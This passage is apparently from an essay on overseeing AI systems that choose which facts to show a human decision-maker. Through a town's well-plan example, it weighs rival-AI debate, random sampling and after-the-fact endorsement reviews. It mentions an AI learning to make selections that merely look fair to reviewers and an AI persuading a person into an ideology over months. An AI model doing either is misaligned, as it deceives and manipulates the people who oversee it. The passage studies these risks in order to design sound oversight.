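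A second selector that is trying to get the plan rejected, such as the rival AI in a debate, would look for the worst omissions instead of drawing at random, so it is much more likely to find the burial ground. It is less useful for judging the test results if it has the same limited space. Suppose the rival may show three results and picks three failures. The official now knows that at least three tests passed and at least three failed, and should be 28% confident in the plan. Three failures chosen by a rival are about as informative as one drawn at random, because the rival could also have shown her three failures for about a third of sound plans. If the rival may show every failure, she learns that six tests failed, and her confidence should fall to 2%. The town should therefore use a rival to find unusual facts and random draws to judge how common the ordinary ones are.

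The remaining proposal is to ask whether the official would endorse the selection if she saw everything it left out. This gives sensible answers in the clear cases. The official would object to a file with only three passes in it if she saw all ten tests. A user who saw the full list of programs would be glad the assistant removed the ones that don't work. The judge would object that the prosecutor could have ordered a better investigation. The proposal also allows for an official with unusual concerns, since she can say she would have wanted to hear about the mill pond.

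However, she can't look at everything, which is why she needs a selection. She could review the omissions for one decision in every twenty, as long as the AI doesn't know in advance which one. Developers would also have to avoid training the AI on her endorsements because, as with ratings, it would learn to make selections that look fair when she reviews them.

Persuasion can also change the person who is asked to endorse it. Someone whom an AI has converted to an ideology over many months will probably be grateful for the conversations, including for what the AI chose to omit. The official should therefore approve the rule for selecting facts before she reads the file, while she still has no stake in the verdict. For the later reviews, the town could ask a colleague who shares her priorities but has not read the AI's case for the wells.
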